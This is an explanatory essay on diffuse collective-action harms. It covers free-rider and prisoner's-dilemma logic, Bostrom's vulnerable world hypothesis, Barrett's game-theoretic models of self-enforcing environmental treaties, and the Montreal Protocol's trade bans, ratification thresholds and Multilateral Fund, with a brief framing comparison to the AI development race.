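# Diffuse Collective-Action Harms: What the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols Teach About the AI Race

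## What is a diffuse collective-action harm?

A diffuse collective-action harm is a large harm made up of many small contributions, each of which benefits the actor who makes it. For example, a person who drives to work adds almost nothing to climate change, but the combined emissions of a billion drivers warm the planet. The drivers don't want this warming, and no single driver could prevent it by staying at home.

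Governments have tried to stop harms of this kind by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Montreal worked far better than Kyoto. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see a similar pattern in the race to build more capable systems, since each developer gains by continuing even if the race endangers everyone.

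### Why each contribution pays

Suppose a trip is worth $1 to the driver and does $2 of damage, spread evenly over a billion people. The driver's own share of the damage is two billionths of a dollar, so the driver gains by taking the trip. But if all billion people take such a trip, each gains $1, suffers $2 of damage, and ends up $1 worse off.

More generally, let *b* be the benefit to the person who acts, *d* the total damage the act does, and *n* the number of people who share the damage equally. Acting pays whenever *b* is greater than *d/n*. Everyone ends up worse off from everyone's acting whenever *d* is greater than *b*. The trouble arises when both are true:

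*d/n* < *b* < *d*

As *n* grows, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero. In a group of billions, almost any private gain is enough.

David Hume described this problem around 1740. He wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand cannot, because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Garrett Cullity quotes the passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), along with one from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto wrote in 1916 that if everyone else refrains from an act that harms the community, the one person who does it will gain far more than he loses as a member of the community.

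Economists call the driver's damage to other people an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. The climate that the driver helps to destabilise is a public good when it is stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, one person's use of such a good leaves no less for anybody else, and nobody can shut others out. If Bob pays for a streetlight and his neighbour Sally pays nothing, she still gets the light, so she is free riding. Where the good depends on people holding back, a free rider benefits from others' restraint without showing any, as a country does when it goes on burning cheap coal while its neighbours pay for cleaner power.

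Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested robbers both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The drivers face the same dilemma, with a billion players instead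 of two.

In a coordination game, by contrast, each player wants to do what enough of the others do, so either general cooperation or general defection can last. The usual example is a pair of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assigns payoffs to these choices. If both hunt stag, they get 4 points each, and if both hunt hare, they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag should therefore do the same (4 beats 2), and one who expects the other to hunt hare should hunt hare too (1 beats 0).

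The two games need different remedies. The hunters will cooperate if they have good reason to trust each other, but trust doesn't help the robbers, because a robber who is certain the other will stay silent still does better by confessing.

Some real problems fall between the two games. A lake may stay clean while most residents avoid fertilizer but turn foul once too many use it. Near that threshold, one person's restraint can decide the outcome and may be worthwhile for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma discusses limits on fossil fuels as a case of this sort, but adds that only small, close-knit groups are likely to know how close they are to the threshold. Everyone else can reason that restraint will be futile if few others join in and unnecessary if many do, which puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma.

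The problem also depends on whether the players are nations or individuals. Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats climate change as a free rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Cullity thinks the problem among individuals is "worse than that". The harm from what old and rich people burn today will fall mostly on the young and on poor people not yet born, so even a perfect agreement among today's drivers might leave those drivers no better off. The $1 trip calculation understates this problem because in it the people who drive are also the people who suffer. This is one reason to study states and the treaties between them instead of drivers.

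### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Many harms with this structure stay local, such as a polluted lake or an overgrazed pasture. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such a harm could wreck civilization. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

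The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features.

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even a law that more than 99 per cent of the population supports.
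- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" also has a threshold. It means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. By Bostrom's reckoning, even the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, most of which came back within a few years.

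Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that might ever exist. Nielsen calls the rival view, which he held implicitly for most of his life, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to turn up.

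Bostrom sorts the ways a world could be vulnerable into four types. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident. For example, a physics experiment might unexpectedly turn the Earth into strange matter. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

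Type-2b matches the drivers. A vulnerability is of this type if, at some level of technology and in the semi-anarchic default condition, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect of their actions is civilizational devastation. Diffuse collective-action harms are a wider category, which includes many that will never come near civilizational devastation but in which the incentives work the same way.

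Type-2a is easy to confuse with it. Here a few powerful actors can each devastate civilization, and they have incentives to act in ways that do so or risk it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which neither superpower could protect its missiles from a surprise attack. Whichever side fired first would survive more or less intact, and each would know that the other knew it. The devastating act may also be a gamble. Had the leaders of the Manhattan Project calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. (Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent machines under this heading, in a note.)

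Both types arise from ordinary motives such as money, convenience and fear of a rival, and neither requires malice. They differ in how much one actor can affect the outcome. In the Type-2a case, a single first strike could be the catastrophe, so having two or three governments become more peaceable would help a great deal. In the Type-2b case, each action, such as a car trip, is too small to cause the catastrophe by itself, and Bostrom writes that one actor's decision to be more careful "would do basically nothing".

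### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates a Type-2b catastrophe with a worse version of actual global warming. His baseline comes from a 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which typical forecasts without significant action had the world 3 to 4.5 °C warmer in 2100 than in 2000. He then imagines that the climate had turned out several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the same emissions meant a rise of 15 or 20 °C. He also imagines that fossil fuels had been more abundant and cheaper to extract, that clean energy had been more expensive and harder to develop, and that the gases had built up for years with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. Bostrom adds that it may also be necessary to rule out geoengineering, or deliberate intervention to cool the planet, before warming becomes a threat to civilization.

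He uses the counterfactual because he thinks actual warming probably falls short of his threshold.

In footnote 24, Bostrom raises a problem with this story and offers a fix. Carbon dioxide stood at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level. If the climate had been as sensitive as the counterfactual requires, complex life, including humans, might never have evolved. He therefore suggests a less remote version based on a gas that industry makes but nature hardly produces. He picks chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were the main cause of ozone depletion and are also very potent greenhouse gases per kilogram. He imagines that industry had found uses for them on a far greater scale, and that their effect on the climate was dramatic, cumulative and slow to appear. This version requires a smaller change in the laws of nature.

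Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction *X* of a year's income, and supposes that civilization collapses if half the world takes it. He guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that half. His evidence is thin. He cites how little most people give to global charity, but concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. The exact figure matters little, though, because if a great moral improvement raised it from 1 per cent to 2, that would prevent collapse only if the private gain happened to lie between the two.

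### Watching people or compelling states

For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom considers surveillance as drastic as making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. Type-2b harms rarely require such surveillance, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. He makes an exception for destructive behaviour that is very hard to observe, and for odder cases such as a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it. His own scenario of delayed warming weakens the argument somewhat, since regulators would have to act on measured emissions years before anyone could point to the damage. But measuring emissions is much less intrusive than watching everybody all the time.

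The problem is harder to solve between states. A state might enforce its environmental laws perfectly and still have no reason to pass them while other states keep polluting. Bostrom's answer is effective global governance, meaning an institution that "could compel every state to do its part".

Nothing like that exists, and not everyone would welcome it. Bostrom warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it might be impossible to undo, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The economist Robin Hanson thought this was incomplete. In a 2018 blog post on the paper, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argued that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more governance should look equally hard for new reasons to fear it, and that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more able to do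 large-scale damage. That doubt applies to Type-1 but not to Type-2b, because a diffuse harm can occur without anyone becoming more able to cause destruction.

Others doubt that compulsion is necessary. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that looked after shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they succeeded where members had reliable information, could talk to one another, cared about their reputations and could punish cheats informally. Small groups with a common culture meet those conditions most easily. Ostrom thought global solutions were possible, but would probably work well only with the support of strong national, regional and local efforts. Bostrom could accept all of this, because he asks for a world that solves such problems reliably, even where the incentives to defect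 are very strong, and successes under favourable conditions do not show that the world can do so.

The historical record is also mixed, as Bostrom acknowledges in footnote 53. He writes that the world's efforts against global warming "do not inspire confidence" in its ability to deal quickly with harder problems of collective action, but that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. He does not explain the difference. Both harms came from gases that a great many people released for ordinary reasons, and no world government oversaw either set of negotiations. Either the ozone treaty did something that the climate treaty did not, or ozone was the easier problem.

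## When can a treaty hold without a world government?

Bostrom's remedy for diffuse harms between states was an institution that could compel governments. The economist Scott Barrett started from the fact that no such institution exists. Governments can refuse to sign a treaty, and those that have signed can usually withdraw after giving notice. A treaty can therefore last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

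*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two mathematical models of treaties that no world government enforces. In both, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource. Barrett returned to the subject in a book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and in many later papers. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) gives the usual version of the theory, which has three stages. First, each country decides for itself whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself.

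The second stage assumes that members keep their commitments. Barrett defends this by citing the custom in international law that treaties bind the states that ratify them. International law also lets states stay out, so in this theory the hard part is getting countries to join.

### Ten identical countries

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each either cuts its emissions or doesn't. The numbers here are invented, but the reasoning is Barrett's. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5. If all ten cut, each gains 6.5, which is the benefit of 10 minus the cost of 3.5. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2.5 if it doesn't cut, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

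A treaty changes the calculation because each member counts the benefits of its cuts to the other members as well as to itself. In a treaty of three, each cut costs 3.5 but brings the members a total of only 3, so they don't cut and the treaty has no effect. In a treaty of four, each cut brings the members a total of 4, so they all cut. Each member then receives 4 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while each of the six outsiders receives 4 and pays nothing.

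This treaty is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth country gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 (5 minus 3.5) by joining. A treaty of five would lose a member, since any of the five could go from 1.5 to 4 by leaving.

All ten countries can't hold a treaty together just by agreeing that everyone will stop if anyone leaves. The threat would work if countries believed it, but once one country had left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by carrying on. They would therefore carry on, and the country that left would get 9 instead of 6.5. In the treaty of four, if one country leaves, the other three stop because stopping is then best for them. Barrett's theory allows only threats that a country would want to carry out.

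The total gain from the treaty is 26 (four members with 0.5 each and six outsiders with 4 each), compared with 65 under full cooperation. The theory does not determine which four countries join, and each member would rather be one of the six outsiders.

### The paradox of cooperation

If cutting costs each country 1.5 instead of 3.5, cooperation is worth more than before, since each country would gain 8.5 if all ten cut, or 85 in total. But the stable treaty shrinks to two members. Each cut brings the pair a combined benefit of 2, which exceeds its cost, so two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile. A third country would get 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it stays out. The two members gain 0.5 each and the eight outsiders gain 2 each, for a total of 17.

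Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, gives the general rule. If a cut costs *c* and brings a benefit *g* to each of *n* countries, the number of treaty members, *k*, is the smallest whole number greater than *c/g*. The treaty's total gain is *k*(*ng* − *c*), which is a share *k/n* of the *n*(*ng* − *c*) that full cooperation would bring. With *n* = 10 and *g* = 1, the results are as follows:

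| Cost of a cut | Members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 | 70% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |

Every country joins when there is almost nothing to gain, and hardly any do when there is a great deal. This is the paradox of cooperation, in which treaties achieve least where cooperation would gain most. In this example, the paradox holds strictly for the share of the possible gain that the treaty achieves, but the absolute gain is largest somewhere between the two extremes.

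Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains the paradox by the credibility of punishment. The larger the gains from cooperation, the stiffer the penalty for free riding has to be, and stiff penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. In the ten-country example, the only penalty for leaving is that the others stop cutting emissions, which they don't do when cutting brings large benefits at little cost.

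Adding countries reduces the share of the possible gain that a stable treaty achieves. With a hundred countries and a cost of 3.5, the stable treaty still has four members, and its share falls from 40 per cent to 4.

Treaties can stay small even when countries choose how much to cut. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of this literature, covers a model in which they make this choice and each further cut costs more than the last. Members cut more as the treaty grows, which rewards a country for joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this reward as one half of a carrot-and-stick mechanism, but in this model it is too weak to sustain a large treaty. In a treaty of *m* countries, a member's payoff is (*m* − 1)²/2 if it stays and (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) if it leaves, in units that depend on the costs and benefits. With three members, both payoffs are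 2. With four, a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, so no treaty has more than three members. Making cuts cheaper or the damage worse scales both payoffs equally and doesn't change this limit.

### Adding a trade penalty

So far, outsiders have lost nothing by staying out. Suppose members now restrict trade with them, so that each outsider loses 0.6 for every member. Suppose also that joining means cutting, as in a similar model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019). A cut again costs 3.5.

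If *k* other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.6*k* in trade. If it joins, it avoids this loss but has a net loss of 2.5 from its own cut. Joining is therefore better once five others have joined, because 0.6*k* is then greater than 2.5. The table shows one country's payoffs. The third column is for a harsher case, in which each member also loses 0.6 for every country that stays out.

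| Others who have joined | Join, if members lose nothing | Join, if members lose 0.6 per outsider | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −7.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

There are now two stable outcomes, one in which no country joins and one in which every country does. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game like the stag hunt. Diplomats need to recruit enough countries to reach the tipping point, the number of members above which every remaining country prefers to join. If they succeed, no country incurs the penalty, because none remains outside the treaty.

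Members would lose too if outsiders retaliated with restrictions of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg expect outsiders to do so, since retaliation is their best response and a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. In the example, this raises the tipping point from five others to seven, which makes joining much riskier. A government that has no idea what the other nine will do, and treats each as equally likely to join or stay out, expects 4.5 of them to join on average. Without losses to members, that is just enough to make joining worthwhile (0.6 × 4.5 is 2.7, which is more than 2.5). With those losses, it is far too few. Barrett and Dannenberg prove that in their model of retaliation the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so staying out is always the safer choice for such a government. In their laboratory experiment, groups that chose without a binding agreement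 coordinated less often when the tipping point was higher.

The penalty also has to be big enough. An outsider that faces nine members loses nine times the penalty, and this total must exceed 2.5, or about 0.28 per member. Below that, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. But Barrett warns that harsher penalties tend to be less credible, because trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. He thinks the ozone treaty escaped this problem because of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries that do not restrict it. Trade with outsiders would have undone the members' efforts, so they had their own reason to cut it off.

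### Participation, compliance and deep cuts

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three requirements for a climate treaty. Countries have to join (participation), keep their promises (compliance), and promise deep cuts in emissions. Any one or two of these would be easy to achieve. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which preceded Kyoto, had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance when Barrett wrote, but it did not require any country to cut emissions.

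High compliance can therefore be misleading. Some scholars of international law take the fact that countries generally comply with treaties as evidence that penalties are unnecessary. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett offers another explanation, that countries may sign only treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway.

He also argues that fixing one of the three problems usually shifts the free riding to another. In the ten-country example, suppose the strongest trade penalty the countries can agree on is 0.2 per member. An outsider then loses at most 1.8, less than the 2.5 it saves by not cutting, so a treaty with full cuts fails. The negotiators could halve the required cut. Half a cut costs 1.75 and brings each country 0.5, so a country that holds out saves only 1.25, and joining is worthwhile once seven others have joined. All ten countries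 can now be members, but each gains 3.25, half of the 6.5 it would gain if all ten made full cuts.

Or suppose the penalty is 0.6 again but applies only to countries outside the treaty. A government could then join, avoid the penalty and not cut, which would bring it 9, compared with 6.5 for an honest member and 3.6 for an outsider. To prevent this, the penalty must also apply to members that break their promises. Members that fear missing their targets will then press for easier ones. Something similar happened after the United States announced it would not ratify Kyoto. According to Barrett, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their "sinks" (forests and other things that absorb carbon) before they would ratify, and granting it raised participation but weakened the treaty.

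Researchers disagree about which of the first two requirements is harder to meet. Barrett thinks participation is. The worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, so a punishment that is credible and large enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Harstad considers compliance "arguably more difficult". If a country openly stays out, it can expect the others to cut less from the start, but if it joins and cheats, it can expect them to cut as agreed until they find out. In the treaty of four, an honest member gets 0.5, a country that leaves gets 0, and one that secretly fails to cut gets 3 until the other three notice. The answer therefore depends largely on how quickly members can detect a breach. If they can see it at once, Barrett's argument is hard to fault, but if detection takes a long time, a cheat benefits from the others' agreed cuts in the meantime,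 which an open holdout cannot do.

### Repeated play

The ten countries made a single decision, but real governments deal with one another for decades. Game theorists' folk theorems show that when a game is repeated, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that leaves everyone better off than no cooperation, including full cooperation. Suppose that the ten countries choose every year and that everyone stops cutting forever if anyone cheats. An honest country gets 6.5 every year, and a cheat gets 9 once and then nothing. A government then does better by cooperating if it values a gain next year at more than about 28 per cent of the same gain today, as almost any government would. On this view, the treaties were small only because the model had one round.

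Barrett replies that nobody would carry out the punishment. Once one country has cheated, the other nine are supposed to give up their own gains forever, but they could negotiate a new deal and start again, and a potential cheat knows this. Barrett argues that if a treaty has to survive such renegotiation, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more countries, however patient they are. The second of his 1994 models, a repeated game with this restriction, led to as gloomy a conclusion as the first. Governments do renegotiate, as the members of the ozone treaty did several times in its first decade. Harstad shows that a less drastic punishment can still sustain some cooperation, but countries may have to settle for smaller cuts if the punishment lasts only a few years or if members catch only some of the cheats.

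Repeated negotiation also lets countries use a treaty's length to discourage others from staying out. Harstad describes a result that he and Marco Battaglini published in 2016. A country that has already built its wind farms enters the next negotiation in a weak position, because it can cut emissions cheaply and the others will push it to accept a tight limit. Governments therefore invest too little when a new negotiation is near, so short treaties hurt everyone. If one expected member stays out, the others may choose a short treaty so that they can bring it in at the next round. The holdout then suffers from their low investment too, which makes staying out less attractive, and the treaty can have many more than three members. This result depends on the order of events. When other economists changed that order so that the investment problem disappeared, the treaty became small again.

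Another criticism is that the standard theory assumes that governments are short-sighted. In the theory, a country that leaves a treaty of eight expects the other seven to stay, although some of them may then want to leave too. Harstad explains what happens if countries instead look ahead and cannot rejoin after leaving. In the ten-country example, a treaty of seven would lose members until it reached the stable size of four. A country considering leaving a treaty of eight should therefore expect a gain of 4 if it leaves, compared with 4.5 if it stays. A treaty of eight can therefore hold, which raises the total gain from 26 to 52, out of a possible 65.

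Harstad also calls it unreasonable to assume that there can be only one treaty. If four of the six outsiders form a second treaty, each of them gains 0.5 from it, and it would collapse if any of them left, as the first would. Eight countries are again cutting, and the total is again 52. These assumptions seem at least as realistic as Barrett's, and they change the result substantially.

Treaties often have far more members than the simple theory predicts, but this is weak evidence against the theory unless the treaties also made their members do something costly that they would not have done otherwise. As Barrett argued in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), the easy way to get countries to join a treaty and comply with it is to demand very little of them.

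### Thresholds, unequal countries and conditional promises

In the examples, each cut brings the same benefit, but some harms have a threshold. Suppose that a catastrophe will reduce each country's payoff by a further 5 unless all ten cut. If the other nine are cutting, the tenth gets 6.5 by joining and 4 by refusing (9 minus 5), so full cooperation is now stable even without a trade penalty. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett shows that when countries know where the threshold lies, and the catastrophe is bad enough, a treaty only has to coordinate them.

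Uncertainty about the threshold usually undoes this. Suppose the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each cut then lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 0.5 to every country. A cut now brings each country 1.5 in total but costs the country making it 3.5, so countries again face a prisoner's dilemma. The stable treaty has three members, one fewer than without the threat of catastrophe. By contrast, Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference.

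According to Harstad, differences between countries often make the stable treaty smaller, but they also allow for payments between countries. If countries are identical, each gains only 1 from another's cut, which is too little to compensate the other country for the 2.5 it would lose by cutting. A country that gained 4 from each cut would cut without any treaty and could profitably pay others to do the same. Harstad cites a 2001 paper in which Barrett showed that when countries are very unequal, a large treaty may be impossible without payments. Payments don't remove free riding, though. In Barrett's account of the ozone treaty, they changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries, and each rich country would still have preferred the others to pay.

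A treaty can also make its promises conditional. Most treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so no government has to act before enough others have committed themselves. Even requiring all ten countries to ratify would not solve the original problem without a trade penalty. If the condition held, any country that refused would get 0 instead of 6.5. But once nine have ratified, they can gain 5.5 each by dropping the condition and going ahead, and the tenth can see that they will. Kyoto required ratification by a substantial number of countries, and Barrett judged that this condition had done little to change behaviour.

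The same clause is much more useful with a trade penalty, because the penalty turns the problem into one of coordination. In the version where members lose from the penalty too, the treaty could take effect once seven countries had ratified it. If fewer than seven ratified, they would have no obligations. If seven ratified, the other three would want to follow, and each country would end up with 6.5. Governments would therefore risk nothing by ratifying early. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the ozone treaty this way, with the ban on trading CFCs with outsiders creating a tipping point and the minimum number of ratifications helping countries reach it.

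## What did the Montreal Protocol require, and what has it achieved?

The Montreal Protocol has the two features that Barrett and Dannenberg modelled, a ban on trade with countries that have not joined and a minimum number of ratifications. It also has several others, some of which negotiators added later. The version governments signed in 1987 was much weaker than the one in force today.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

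In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

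Several governments acted before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans. The European Community did less, agreeing in 1980 to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level. Manufacturers could easily find other propellants for deodorant, but replacing the CFCs in refrigerators and foam was harder, and world production was growing again by the early 1980s.

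International talks moved slowly. According to the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*'s *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a UN conference adopted a plan of action in 1977, treaty negotiations began in 1981, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention commits its members to cooperate on research and monitoring but doesn't require them to cut anything.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted a loss on this scale. Scientists later found that chlorine destroys ozone much faster on the surfaces of cloud particles. These particles form in the very cold air that winds trap over Antarctica in winter.

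Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and to half from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of three halons, fire-fighting gases that contain bromine. The treaty needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. It entered into force on schedule on 1 January 1989.

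Halving the use of CFCs would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. The parties to the treaty therefore tightened the rules repeatedly. Some of their later decisions cover two families of substitutes: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none.

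| Meeting | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFC use in rich countries by 2000; add more CFCs and two solvents; create a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the rich countries' CFC deadline forward to 1996; add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide; set up a non-compliance procedure |
| Montreal, 1997 | Require licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Add bromochloromethane; extend the controls on HCFCs |
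| Kigali, 2016 | Add HFCs, because they warm the climate |

### Limits on production and consumption

The treaty limits what each country produces and what it consumes, where consumption has a special definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

For example, a country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tonnes. A limit on production alone would place no obligations on countries without chemical factories, and a limit on consumption alone would let a country keep expanding its factories for export.

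Neither limit applies directly to emissions. Gas counts in the year a factory makes it, although it may not leak out of a refrigerator for decades. This makes the rules far easier to check, since officials can measure the output of chemical plants and the cargo at ports but can't monitor every refrigerator for leaks. But old equipment and foam keep leaking after production has stopped.

To calculate the total that the Protocol limits, countries multiply the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, and add up the results. CFC-113, a solvent, has a potential of 0.8, so ten tonnes of it count the same as eight tonnes of CFC-11. A government can therefore decide which CFCs to give up first, as long as its weighted total stays under the limit.

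The limits do not expire. Once a phase-out deadline passes, a country's allowance stays at zero, except for uses the parties agree to exempt. For years they exempted CFCs in asthma inhalers.

### Trade with outsiders

The 1987 text required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. It also provided for a ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties considered a further ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but decided it wasn't practical.

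A country that hadn't joined could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits. The restrictions therefore penalized countries for failing to limit the chemicals, as the theory of trade penalties requires, and not merely for failing to sign. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033.

### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

The original treaty gave developing countries a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person, and their use could grow during that time. They eventually had to stop using CFCs by 2010, compared with 1996 for rich countries.

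Developing countries also get money from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London. It pays the "incremental costs" of complying, meaning the costs a country would not have had without the treaty. For example, the fund can pay to replace a refrigerator factory's gas-filling equipment so that it can use a new coolant, but not for a bigger factory that the owner wanted anyway. Rich countries contribute most of the money, and the parties set a new budget every three years. An executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others decides how to spend it.

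Incremental costs are hard to estimate in practice. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that small countries complained at the July 2026 talks that training technicians and running a national programme cost them nearly as much as they cost larger users. The experts who estimate the fund's needs also deduct 15 per cent from manufacturers' support to allow for foreign ownership.

### Changing the rules and enforcing them

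Three panels of experts advise the parties, one on atmospheric science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The technology and economics panel has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteer specialists, who report on which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. In 2026, its fire specialists warned that new aircraft will rely on halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, although they expect supplies to run out around 2035.

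The parties can act on such advice in two ways. They can add a new substance through an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, or tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every party automatically. In 2007 they used an adjustment to bring the HCFC phase-out forward by ten years, to 2020 for rich countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment.

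The difference matters because parliaments are slow and governments often do nothing. A government can avoid an amendment by doing nothing, but it has to obey an adjustment unless it leaves the treaty, which would expose it to the trade ban. The text allows the parties to adopt adjustments by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, but they have always settled matters by consensus.

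Governments report their production and trade of controlled substances every year. If a country misses a target, a committee of ten parties investigates why and recommends what to do. Usually the country agrees to a plan with deadlines and gets help meeting it, but the parties can also suspend its rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in these substances. They first did this in November 2025, when they barred trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties.

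### The recovery of the ozone layer

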